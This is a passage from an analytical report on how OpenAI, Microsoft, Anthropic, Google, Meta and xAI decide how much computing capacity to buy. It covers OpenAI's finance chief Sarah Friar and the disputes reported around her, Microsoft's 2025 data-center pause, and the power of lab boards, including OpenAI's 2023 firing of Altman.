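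This split the compute decision between two chains of command that met only at Altman. The people planning the data centers worked for him, while Friar, who had to find the money, worked for Simo. A finance chief who thinks a contract is too large would normally tell the chief executive directly, but Friar's formal route was now through Simo, who did not control compute. Friar could still talk to Altman, and the reporting line alone doesn't show that he had stopped listening to her. But the new structure made it easier to hold a meeting about compute without her.

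### The "backstop" remark

Three months later, on November 5, 2025, Friar caused a public row over how to pay for all this. While discussing ways to finance AI chips at a *Wall Street Journal* conference, she brought up a government "backstop," or guarantee. She said it could "really drop the cost of the financing but also increase the loan-to-value," according to the television station KION. She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

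Loan-to-value is the share of a purchase that lenders will cover. If they will cover 60 percent of a $10 billion chip purchase, the buyer has to find the other $4 billion. If a government guarantee persuades them to cover 80 percent, the buyer needs only $2 billion, and taxpayers bear part of the loss if the buyer can't repay.

The interviewer then asked whether OpenAI was discussing such a backstop with the White House. Friar replied that the White House regularly asked for OpenAI's views but that she had "nothing to announce," according to a partial transcript in *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

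Friar retracted the remark that night on LinkedIn. "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments," she wrote, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. ITPro also quotes her as saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point," which was that American strength in technology needs both the private sector and the government. Altman said the next day, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers." Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) quotes him adding that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren nevertheless wrote to OpenAI that she was concerned it was "laying the groundwork for government guarantees," and cited a letter the company had sent to the White House science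 office nine days before Friar spoke.

These on-the-record statements are weak evidence of a rift. By November 6 Friar and Altman had both ruled out a guarantee. In her original remark, Friar was also looking for a cheaper way to pay for a very large compute program, not opposing it. A guarantee would have reduced OpenAI's potential losses on chips it turned out not to need, which a finance chief tends to worry about. Without one, OpenAI and its lenders had to carry the whole risk.

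Friar also said at the conference that an "IPO is not on the cards right now," according to Tangermann in *Bail Me Out, Don*. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.

### The two reports of April 2026

Simo went on medical leave at the start of April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that Friar, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief revenue officer Denise Dresser would split oversight of business and operations while Simo was away. Friar's duties therefore grew within days of The Information, a technology news site, reporting that she was losing influence.

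The Information based its account on unnamed sources. It reported that Friar doubted OpenAI would be ready to list its shares in 2026 or that revenue would support its compute commitments. Hinchliffe (2026) noted in an April 6 summary that Altman wanted to list that year. The Information also reported that Altman had excluded Friar from key financial meetings. Her absence from one of them was "notable and awkward," in words Nusca quotes, because she had taken part in an earlier conversation on the same topic.

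That last detail makes the claim more credible than general talk of tension, since it must come from someone who knew about both conversations. It doesn't show why Friar was absent or how often this happened. A chief executive might leave out a finance chief to avoid her objections, or because the meeting was about something outside Simo's side of the company. The second explanation fits poorly with a meeting about finance, though the reporting line would have given Altman an excuse.

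On April 27 *The Wall Street Journal* published a more damaging account, also from unnamed sources. It reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue and user targets, that Friar was worried about whether the company could pay for future computing contracts, and that directors had questioned Altman's push for more capacity. According to Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI CFO reportedly at odds with Sam Altman over missed revenue target*, the Journal's sources said Friar's desire for more spending discipline had caused disagreement with Altman. The claim about the directors may matter most for compute spending, because directors can refuse a contract, and an earlier OpenAI board briefly fired Altman in 2023.

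Altman and Friar answered together. They called the report "ridiculous" and said they were "totally aligned."

The denial directly contradicts the story of a quarrel between Altman and Friar, but it does not address OpenAI's revenue, its number of users or what the directors had asked. It is also compatible with Friar having raised the worry and then accepted Altman's decision, as companies usually expect of an executive who loses an argument. Friar could not easily have declined to sign, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and a finance chief's refusal to deny such a report would have confirmed it.

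The wider stock market did not react. Edwards reported that futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were flat the next morning, after the index had closed at a record high. This is weak evidence of how investors judged the companies that had built or financed data centers for OpenAI, because those companies had much more to lose.

### From Simo's exit to December

Simo did not return from medical leave to her full-time job. On July 9 she announced that she would become a part-time adviser because her recovery from a chronic illness would take much longer than she had expected, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026). Nothing connects her departure to the argument over compute.

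Simo's departure from her full-time role left Friar without the boss she had reported to for eleven months. OpenAI divided Simo's duties among Brockman, Kwon and Friar, according to eWeek's *Fidji Simo Leaves Full-Time OpenAI Role to Prioritize Health* (2026), which cites the Journal. Dresser would report to Brockman. Neither eWeek nor Hinchliffe names Friar's new boss. Because she took over part of Simo's job, she most likely went back to reporting to Altman, but that is an inference. Her new boss could also be Brockman, whose own role grew considerably over the summer.

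More executives left in August. Dresser left after eight months in the job, and Brad Lightcap announced his departure the same week. Lightcap had been chief operating officer for four years, according to Fortune (2026). The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Brockman had called Dresser to tell her that her time was ending. An unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described the exits as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders, while Brockman publicly presented them as a change of focus. Several senior safety staff also left.

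The departures closest to the compute program got less attention. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, counted at least 11 senior exits since April and reported that three Stargate leaders, Peter Hoeschele, Shameez Hemani and Anuj Saharan, had moved to Meta by mid-July. It also said that Friar's role in key financial decisions had weakened and that OpenAI had shut her out of some meetings. This is so close to The Information's account that it probably repeats it, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

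By late August, Brockman ran nearly all of OpenAI's commercial operation and answered only to Altman, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Brockman told reporters in July that he had been "very focused" on compute the year before. After a year of building up capacity, he was now also responsible for the sales that had to pay for it. This could make the computing and sales plans fit together better, but it also means that a finance chief who doubts the sales forecast has to challenge someone with a stake in both.

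Meanwhile OpenAI's compute plans grew from a $600 billion target in February to an $856 billion forecast in July, though the forecast covered somewhat more. Friar defended this kind of spending in a podcast interview on September 10, comparing it to building railroads, according to 赵's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？*. She said new capacity takes one to three years to appear, so her team was already studying the years 2030 to 2035 and had to pay now for what OpenAI would need then. She also said that computing equipment she had bought a year earlier would now sell for three to five times what she paid.

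Friar was describing prices during a shortage. In a bad year, buyers might pay less than OpenAI had paid, so the company could still order too much computing capacity. She surely knows this, but a finance chief is unlikely to explain on a podcast how the company might fail to pay its suppliers.

The share listing was also delayed. In April it was widely expected in late 2026. OpenAI filed for it some weeks before Simo stepped down, according to Parekh, but by August the target was 2027, and it had not changed by December.

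OpenAI's revenue growth picked up in the summer and stalled in the autumn. Parekh cites a *Financial Times* report from August that annualized revenue had risen 35 percent since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion, after a sluggish start to the year. That implies about $30 billion at the beginning of July. Annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion by the end of September. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20 percent below OpenAI's internal plan, according to a Journal report summarized by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The plan must therefore have called for about $62 billion.

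These figures come from unnamed sources, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates annualized revenue. The company said on the record that its annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was "scaling rapidly." This time investors in AI companies did react. On December 4, shares in Nvidia fell 8 percent and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, fell 12 percent. Nvidia's chief executive had testified at a difficult Senate hearing the day before, so the news about OpenAI explains only part of the fall.

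Forlini also summarizes reporting on OpenAI's finances. The Information put the expected cash burn for 2026 at $45 billion, more than the company had planned. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had lowered the valuation and the amount it was seeking in its latest fundraising, and was still struggling to reach the reduced target of $20 billion. A person familiar with the finances told Fortune that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

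At the 2026 burn rate of $45 billion a year, $130 billion would last almost three years, and the $20 billion would add about five months. But OpenAI expected to burn more in later years. The July forecast of $278 billion through 2030 implies an average of about $58 billion a year after 2026, and at that rate the $130 billion would last a little over two years. OpenAI was therefore in no danger of running out of money in December 2026, but it would need a successful share listing or another large private fundraising well before the end of the decade.

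### Sidelined, exaggerated or partly heeded?

The April claims differ a good deal in how much supports them, apart from the unnamed sources.

| Claim | Standing | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friar reported to Simo from August 2025 | Documented | Nusca and Hinchliffe both state it as fact |
| Altman left her out of some financial meetings | Anonymously reported | None on the record |
| She doubted that OpenAI could list in 2026 | Anonymously reported | She said in November 2025 that a listing was "not on the cards"; OpenAI later moved its target to 2027 |
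| She feared that revenue would not cover future contracts | Anonymously reported; she and Altman called the Journal's report "ridiculous" | She defended paying early for capacity in September 2026 |
| She and Altman disagreed over spending | Anonymously reported; both denied it | Joint statement that they were "totally aligned" |
| OpenAI missed revenue and user targets | Anonymously reported | The August report of a sluggish start to the year fits the revenue claim |
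| Directors questioned Altman's push for capacity | Anonymously reported | None on the record |

One reading is that Altman sidelined Friar, his finance chief. Her reporting line supports this, because it distanced her from the compute decisions eight months before anyone reported a dispute. The account of the meetings, if accurate, supports it too, as does the rise in OpenAI's compute forecast after she had reportedly called for restraint.

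But Friar also gained duties in April and again in July. Hinchliffe writes that she was busy preparing the share listing. In August she told investors that OpenAI's business from companies had overtaken its business from consumers. She kept her job through a summer in which the chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer both lost or left theirs. If Altman wanted a finance chief who never objected, he could have used the reshuffle to replace her. Still, Friar may have had plenty of authority over accounting, investors and the listing, but little over how much compute to buy.

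Leaks may also have turned an ordinary debate into a feud. Finance chiefs are supposed to ask what happens if revenue disappoints, and with commitments this large it would be alarming if Friar had not. She and Altman could have accepted the same forecast and still wanted different amounts of computing. People who leak to reporters often have their own reasons, such as delaying a listing or settling a score, and two outlets that reported similar things within a month may have had the same sources. In her public statements, from the backstop remark to the September podcast, Friar sounds like someone trying to make the compute program work.

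Friar's public statements are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because a finance chief preparing a share sale cannot say publicly that she doubts the company can pay. She could also want a great deal of compute and still think the next contract is one too many. If she and Altman were only having an ordinary debate, the claim that she was left out of meetings is the hardest thing to explain, because there would have been no need to exclude her.

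On the most hopeful reading, Friar's objections partly worked. The listing moved to the year she reportedly preferred, and directors reportedly asked Altman the questions she would have wanted them to ask. OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn through 2030 also fell between May and July because partners would finance much of the construction, which is the kind of change a finance chief would look for if she could not shrink the program.

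But each of these has another explanation. Even without Friar's advice, OpenAI had good reasons to delay its listing: revenue had started the year slowly, several top executives had left, and Apple had sued the company over trade secrets. Financing from partners helps Altman get more compute as much as it helps Friar protect the cash. The public accounts don't identify any contract that OpenAI dropped, cut or postponed because she objected. Such a contract would be much better evidence that the check worked than a change in the listing date.

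The available evidence best supports the claim that Altman and Friar disagreed about the listing date. They probably also disagreed somewhat about compute. Friar's formal position was weak in the year when it mattered, and there is little evidence that she changed how much compute OpenAI bought.

### Why the revenue shortfall does not settle who was right

Friar reportedly worried in April that revenue would fall short, and by the end of November 2026 it had. The shortfall doesn't necessarily prove she was right.

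This argument is unreliable because it would have led to the opposite conclusion two months earlier. Annualized revenue rose by about two-thirds between the start of July and the end of September. Anyone judging the dispute then would probably have sided with Altman, and might have blamed Friar for nearly leaving OpenAI without the capacity to serve its new customers. None of the contracts they had argued about in April had changed in the meantime.

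Missing a plan by 20 percent is also not very surprising in a market like this. In the earlier worked example, where demand had a log standard deviation of 0.5, demand would fall at least 20 percent below the median about one time in three. An order that is sensible on average has to allow for that. Internal sales plans are often ambitious targets rather than median forecasts, and if OpenAI's was, a miss is even less informative.

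OpenAI's revenue for 2026 may come close to the roughly $36 billion projected in its July presentation. Altman had said that annualized revenue would pass $20 billion by the end of 2025. If it then rose steadily to $30 billion by July and $50 billion by the end of September, and stayed there through December, revenue for 2026 would be about $35 billion. On this rough estimate, the shortfall would reduce revenue only slightly in 2026 but much more in 2027, because OpenAI would begin that year at an annualized $50 billion instead of more than $62 billion.

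The Journal's sources blamed the shortfall at least partly on a poor reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. If customers left because they preferred a rival's model, OpenAI may have too much capacity for serving them, as Friar is said to have feared. But Altman could reply that better models take more research compute, and that buying less in 2025 would have made the problem worse. The revenue figures don't show which argument is right, because they reflect only what happened with the compute OpenAI had.

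Judging the decisions fairly would require knowing what Altman and Friar each recommended, what forecast they had and how much OpenAI could avoid paying in a bad year. The last is the easiest to find out, because OpenAI will have to tell investors about its main commitments before it goes public, as Anthropic did. The exit terms will show how expensive conditions like those at the end of 2026 could become if they lasted.

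## How do Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI settle the question?

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly urged restraint in spending on computing, with little effect. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, slowed the building of data centers, and the company then ran short of them. Less is public about the other four companies. Anthropic's finance chief has explained how it buys compute, and current and former Google staff have described how Google divides its compute. At Meta and xAI, a founder makes the final decision.

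### How Microsoft's finance chief slowed construction

Late in 2024 Microsoft was spending more in a quarter than it had once spent in a year. Amy Hood, the finance chief, doubted the company's internal projections and thought the spending might get out of hand, according to several people who worked with her cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft CFO’s AI Spending Runs Up Against Tech Bubble Fears* (2026). She slowed or halted multiple projects. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, presumably accepted this, since a finance chief could hardly do it against his wishes.

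Outsiders noticed Microsoft's cutbacks in February 2025, when analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that it had canceled data center leases in the United States (Vlastelica and Purnell, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*, 2025). A month later, they said Microsoft had abandoned projects in the US and Europe that would have used 2 gigawatts of electricity. In April, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pulls Back on Data Centers From Chicago to Jakarta* (2025) listed halted talks or delays in Indonesia, the UK, Australia and three US states. Microsoft's head of cloud operations, Noelle Walsh, then confirmed that the company was "slowing or pausing" some projects.

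Microsoft kept its total spending on plan, at more than $80 billion for the fiscal year ending in June 2025, and Walsh said it had doubled its data center capacity in three years, according to Fortune (2025). Hood told investors that spending would grow more slowly the next year and shift toward short-lived assets, mostly chips and servers, which she called "more directly correlated to revenue," according to CFO Dive. A company can order chips and servers once it has customers for them, but it has to start buildings and power connections much earlier. Hood had therefore held back the buildings and power connections, which would take longest to restart.

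By October 2025 Microsoft had changed course. It reported capital spending of $34.9 billion for the quarter, 74 percent more than a year earlier, according to Keegan, and said spending growth would speed up instead of slowing. "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," Hood told investors on an earnings call, according to ARPU's *Microsoft's AI Problem Is Not Demand. It's Regret*.

The shortage had led Microsoft to restrict new cloud subscriptions in some locations by spring 2026. Microsoft was also buying other developers' data center projects, renting from CoreWeave and Nscale, and holding weekly meetings to divide computing power among its business units, according to PYMNTS's *Companies Balance AI Opportunities With Fear of AI Bubble*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. In July, Microsoft executives told Business Insider that the company served Copilot, its AI assistant,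 before customers of its Azure cloud. It had also raised its cloud sales quotas by 30 percent, according to Stanciuc's *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (2026).

### Did the pause cause Microsoft's shortage?

Many Microsoft executives came to regret the pause and saw it as an important cause of the shortage, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report summarized by 李 in *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*. They are unnamed, and some may have lost the original argument to Hood, but the timing and size of the pause give their view some support.

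Hood had already described Microsoft as "short of power and space" on an earnings call before most of the pullback became public, according to ITPro's *Analysts think Microsoft's data center rollback is bad news*. Given the usual building time, most sites that Microsoft dropped around the start of 2025 would have opened in 2026 or 2027, so the pause explains little of the shortage in 2025 but could explain a good part of it in 2026.

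The abandoned projects were also large. They totaled 2 gigawatts, about as much as Microsoft's entire capacity for AI chips in September 2026 and about a sixth of its total data center capacity of roughly 12 gigawatts. Microsoft might not have finished every site by then, or used them all for AI, but the extra space would have helped. Rivals later took over some of the sites, according to ARPU.

TD Cowen's analysts instead attributed the withdrawal largely to Microsoft's decision not to support additional training work for OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. If they were right, Microsoft was giving up space meant for one customer, and Hood's doubts about the wider forecast mattered less. Both explanations could be true, because a finance chief who distrusts a forecast might first cut capacity for the customer whose demand is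 least certain. Either way, Microsoft could have filled the space with other customers later.

Hood's caution was also common at the time. PYMNTS reports that some rivals slowed their building over similar doubts about the forecasts, and Amazon's cloud business paused some leasing talks. This makes it harder to call her decision careless, although it turned out badly.

### What caution cost Microsoft

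Some business went to competitors, but Microsoft has not published how much it lost in sales. It also had to rent capacity from others, and had promised more than $80 billion to Oracle, CoreWeave, Nscale and Nebius, according to the Chinese portal Sina. In the autumn of 2026 Hood lowered Microsoft's spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because some suppliers had delivered late, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). By November the company was reviewing its relationships with these suppliers, EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reported.

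Microsoft generated $19.6 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for new equipment and buildings, in the June 2026 quarter. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, had negative free cash flow. Microsoft's results helped lift its shares 29 percent, according to Anita Ramaswamy of The Information, but she attributes part of the difference in cash flow to leasing. Microsoft leases much more of its capacity than Amazon or Google, which lowers its capital spending now but may leave it with less control over costs later.

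Share prices don't show which mistake was worse. When Microsoft reported a 66 percent rise in quarterly capital spending in January 2026, its shares fell 10.5 percent in a day, cutting its market value by $375 billion, according to the Financial Times' *Microsoft sheds $375bn in market value as AI spending spooks investors*. Investors were punishing Microsoft for spending too much while it was turning customers away.

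Caution was probably the costlier mistake for Microsoft. It gave up data centre space that customers would have used, and it now plans to have 38 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft plans 38 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032*). But this comparison is based on a boom period. If demand had disappointed in 2026, the pause would have looked wise. Microsoft was also profitable enough to correct the error.

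Microsoft could have been careful at a lower cost by finishing more buildings and deciding later how many chips to put in them. Some buildings might have stayed empty, but chips make up most of the cost of an AI data center, so empty buildings cost far less than idle chips. Anthropic Direct works in a similar way.

### How Anthropic's finance chief helps plan the purchase

Krishna Rao, who joined Anthropic as finance chief in May 2024, said in a May 2026 interview that he spends 30 to 40 percent of his time on compute, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. The company builds its demand forecast from the bottom up and then plans for a range of outcomes. Rao weighs the same two dangers as Amodei, according to Machine Heart's *How AI Companies Spending Billions Solve the ‘Buy Too Much or Too*.

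Anthropic also has a chief compute officer, whom Rao mentioned in the interview. The two probably prepare large purchases together, and Amodei and the board probably approve them, but Anthropic has not described the process or said whether Rao can block a contract. No disagreement between Rao and Amodei has become public. Rao is well placed to change a deal early, while its size and exit terms are still open, but he may find it harder to oppose a purchase later if he helped design it.

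Anthropic reduces the cost of ordering too much computing by using three kinds of chips, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. It wrote software that lets it move work among the three kinds, and it can switch the same chips between training models, helping its own staff and serving customers.

Forlini reports that the company tells investors to judge the result by its revenue per dollar spent on compute, a ratio it says it is focused on improving. The ratio fell in the third quarter of 2026. It gives the finance chief a simple test, but a lab can raise it for a while by buying too little compute and turning customers away. It also covers only compute the lab is already paying for, so a huge contract for 2029 doesn't affect it until then.

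In December 2025 Amodei still sounded reluctant to buy computing. "I think I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center," he told Fortune (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue then grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter, according to Invest Like the Best's *The Cone of Uncertainty* (2026). At the tenfold yearly growth of earlier years, it would have reached only about $16 billion that quarter. Amodei could sign much larger contracts without becoming less cautious, because the low end of any sensible revenue forecast had risen so much.

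Anthropic was short of computing capacity and needed some that was already built, which SpaceX had in its Colossus data centers. The first contract was worth up to $45 billion, according to InterCapital, but its short notice period suited a cautious buyer. Anthropic had also generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, by Mowshowitz's count, so it was not relying on new investors to pay the monthly bill.

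Anthropic's deal to lease Google's chips spreads the risk differently. Lenders led by funds that Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion, which they release in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, according to the research group Epoch AI. The amount lent therefore stays in line with the equipment they could seize. Broadcom's possible losses grow during delivery and shrink as Anthropic pays its rent. If Anthropic failed, the lenders and Broadcom would share the loss with its shareholders, so they also have a reason to check its forecasts.

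### How Google divides its chips

Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs," since Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have their own AI products. But The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) reports that current and former Google employees told Bloomberg they felt they were sometimes losing computing power to paying customers. Google's cloud business, its search business and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, all want the same chips.

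Google says it divides its computing resources through a "rigorous, ongoing process", but its statement does not name a committee or its members. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, spends an hour each week reviewing how much compute individual projects and teams use, according to the newsletter ARPU. Amin Vahdat, the head of AI infrastructure, has reported directly to him since December 2025 (Albergotti, 2025, *Google names new chief of AI infrastructure buildout*). Pichai therefore hears from the person who supplies the chips as well as from the people competing for them.

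The role of Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, in these decisions is not publicly known. Her job would normally give her more influence over total spending than over how Google divides it. Alphabet expected its capital spending to total $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*.

Google once let researchers at Google Brain, a lab it merged with DeepMind in 2023, divide computing power among themselves. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips, and the price rose and fell with demand. Some borrowed the credits of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. Google still keeps a pool of computing power for individual researchers, but it shrinks when the company trains a large model. In 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one such training run, according to Andrew Dai, who later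 left to found a startup.

Pichai has said that leaders focus on giving DeepMind what it needs to build the best models, but Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, think the cloud business won. They estimate that Anthropic is buying more than 20 percent of the TPUs Google ships from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027. They also saw Google's replacement of DeepMind's leaders in August as a victory for Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. This is an outside opinion, and they were overconfident in putting the odds of Google returning to the frontier at zero, since its Gemini 4 is now among the strongest public models.

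The sales to Anthropic still affect DeepMind. Google can move its own chips from cloud customers to researchers only if no customer has reserved them, and a long contract reserves them for years. But Google Cloud had more than $460 billion in contracted work by spring 2026, which makes it much safer for Alphabet to keep building.

### Meta and xAI: the founder decides

Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its finance chief, Susan Li, cannot turn to shareholders to overrule him. In September 2025 he told the podcast *Access* that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk.

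Li presents Meta's spending forecasts to investors and oversees how the company pays for them. Some investors were uneasy when Meta signaled higher spending and issued debt in the autumn of 2025, according to Axios' *Microsoft hiccup is the latest sign of AI anxiety* (2025). That October, Meta agreed to lease a large data center in Louisiana from a venture owned mostly by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl. The first lease lasts four years, but Meta guaranteed part of the site's value in case it leaves. A finance chief can influence terms like these even when a founder has chosen the project's size. It is not publicly known whether Li ever argued for a smaller program.

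xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost its finance chief in the middle of its expansion. Mike Liberatore joined in April 2025 and left at the end of July, after helping to raise about $10 billion in debt and shares. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that September that several executives had left xAI after clashing with two of Musk's advisers, Jared Birchall and John Hering, over how the company was run and its financial health. The account rests on unnamed sources. It suggests that xAI's finance chief had to deal with people close to the founder who had no need to win an argument about the budget. It does not show that Liberatore opposed any particular compute purchase.

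Liberatore soon moved to OpenAI, where he reported to Friar. In October xAI gave his old job to Anthony Armstrong, a former Morgan Stanley banker who had advised Musk on buying Twitter. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's long-serving finance chief, Bret Johnsen, became responsible for the combined company's finances. It is unclear how much say Johnsen has over compute, or whether Armstrong kept a separate role.

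Kan and colleagues describe Meta and SpaceX as renting out compute their own labs do not need, while keeping the ability to take it back for their researchers. The exit clause in SpaceX's contract with Anthropic lets Musk reclaim the capacity Anthropic rents. Musk's decision to build so much looks much better because Anthropic ran short of compute when SpaceX had some to spare. In a weak market he might have found no customer, or only one paying far less.

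### Committees, finance chiefs and founders

| Company | Who shapes the order | Who could slow it | Known disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Hood and the staff who prepare demand projections | Hood, who did so around 2025 | Executives reportedly regretted the pause later |
| Anthropic | Probably Rao and the chief compute officer | Amodei and the board; Rao's power to block is unknown | None public |
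| Google | Pichai, with cloud, search and DeepMind competing for chips | Pichai; Ashkenazi's part is unknown | Researchers complain about their share |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg; Li can influence the financing | None public |
| xAI | Musk | Musk | Executives reportedly clashed with Musk's advisers in 2025 |

A committee or a weekly meeting like Microsoft's can move chips from a project that needs them less to one that needs them more, but it is much less suited to deciding how many chips to buy. Everyone there wants a bigger share, and buying more chips is the easiest way to satisfy them all, so the group will tend to ask for too many unless someone present also has to find the money.

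A finance chief who can stop projects corrects for this but can also overcorrect, as happened at Microsoft. The finance chief needs some way to notice the mistake, such as a regular count of the customers the company has turned away. Hood reversed course within about a year, but by then Microsoft had lost time it could not recover.

A founder can act faster than either because they don't have to persuade a committee, so the company can take a site while rivals are still studying it. But the whole order depends on one person's view of the future, and a finance chief who disagrees can do little except negotiate better terms or leave. Employees also have little reason to present a gloomy forecast when the founder has said that building too little is the worse mistake.

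The consequences of a bad decision depend heavily on who pays for it. Microsoft could cover a $20 billion loss with about one quarter's free cash flow at its June 2026 rate, while OpenAI was struggling late that year to raise the same amount from investors. A lab that must keep raising money also tends to need it when it is hardest to raise, because weak sales both make the bills harder to pay and put off investors. The lab can run out of cash even if demand recovers a year later.

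A profitable parent can wait out that year or use the spare chips in its other businesses. But even Google's parent, Alphabet, planned to raise $80 billion in outside money for its AI expansion in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*.

There is also a danger that the parent of a lab inside such a company will find a more profitable use for the compute. Google's researchers have already complained about this. xAI no longer has to raise money on its own, but SpaceX now earns more than $1 billion a month by renting compute to Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors.

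## What can the labs' boards do about compute spending?

A finance chief who loses an argument with the chief executive can still take the matter to the board, which normally must approve contracts worth billions of dollars. But ordinary shareholders at the frontier labs have little or no say in choosing the directors. A nonprofit appoints all of OpenAI's directors, a trust and seven founders control board elections at Anthropic, and Meta and SpaceX each have a founder who holds most of the votes.

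Directors have three powers over compute spending. They can refuse a contract, demand information such as what the company would owe in a bad year, or dismiss the chief executive. It also matters who can dismiss the directors, because directors who might lose their seats over a vote tend to vote more cautiously.

Refusing one contract is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and refusing early enough may make a dismissal unnecessary. But directors can't refuse sensibly without seeing the figures, which management prepares.

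### OpenAI's two overlapping boards

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of that company, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, so it accepted conditions. Under its memorandum with California, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

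The main published conditions concern the company's mission, its directors and safety. None of them limits capital spending or requires the Foundation to approve a compute contract. The commercial board approves contracts, so if the Foundation thinks that board is committing to too much spending, its remedy is to replace the directors.

It would be awkward for the OpenAI Foundation to act against the commercial company's directors, because many of the same people sit on both boards. When OpenAI reorganized, Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, was the only Foundation director without a seat on the commercial board. Altman had a seat on both. A director who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. If the commercial directors approved a ruinous contract, the Foundation could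 probably act only with the votes of people who had approved it.

One benefit of the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards see the commercial company's papers before it signs a contract, while a fully separate Foundation board might hear of the contract only afterwards. Kolter's committee is the best example of a body with some independence, but its role is safety and security, and it would have to interpret that role very broadly to question a data center lease.

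Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she worries about the shared directors because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Her concern also applies to compute, since a director who believes OpenAI could become one of the most valuable companies in history will find it easy to approve the computing capacity needed to achieve that.

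The conditions may also change. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to list its shares at a reasonable valuation. The listing is now planned for 2027, so OpenAI could have a reason to ask soon.

### The firing that failed

On November 17, 2023, an earlier board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its greatest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but the dismissal did not last. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, and neither OpenAI's investors nor its staff had a vote.

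More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing, so a new team there would have had chips. The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Four days after the firing, Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

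The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety or the company's finances. The firing therefore can't be cited as a dispute over compute, but it does show that directors with full legal control of a company can be unable to use it when the staff and the main investor both refuse to go along.

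A board that dismissed a chief executive for buying too much compute might face even more resistance from staff, because researchers want more chips and many own shares whose value depends on growth. Staff have kept some of their leverage since 2023. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes internal messages from a dispute in which staff made Greg Brockman retreat.

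Investors are harder to predict. In 2023 they wanted Altman back because his departure threatened the value of their shares. If the directors could show that a contract would probably bankrupt the company, the same investors might well support them. The 2023 board also made its task harder by giving almost no public explanation and having no permanent successor ready.

In practice, directors are much more likely to influence compute spending by asking questions and by refusing or shrinking individual contracts. Employees may never hear about a contract the board turned down. Directors reportedly questioned Altman's push for capacity in April 2026, which is the mildest of these options, and it is unclear whether they went further.

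### Anthropic's trust and its founders

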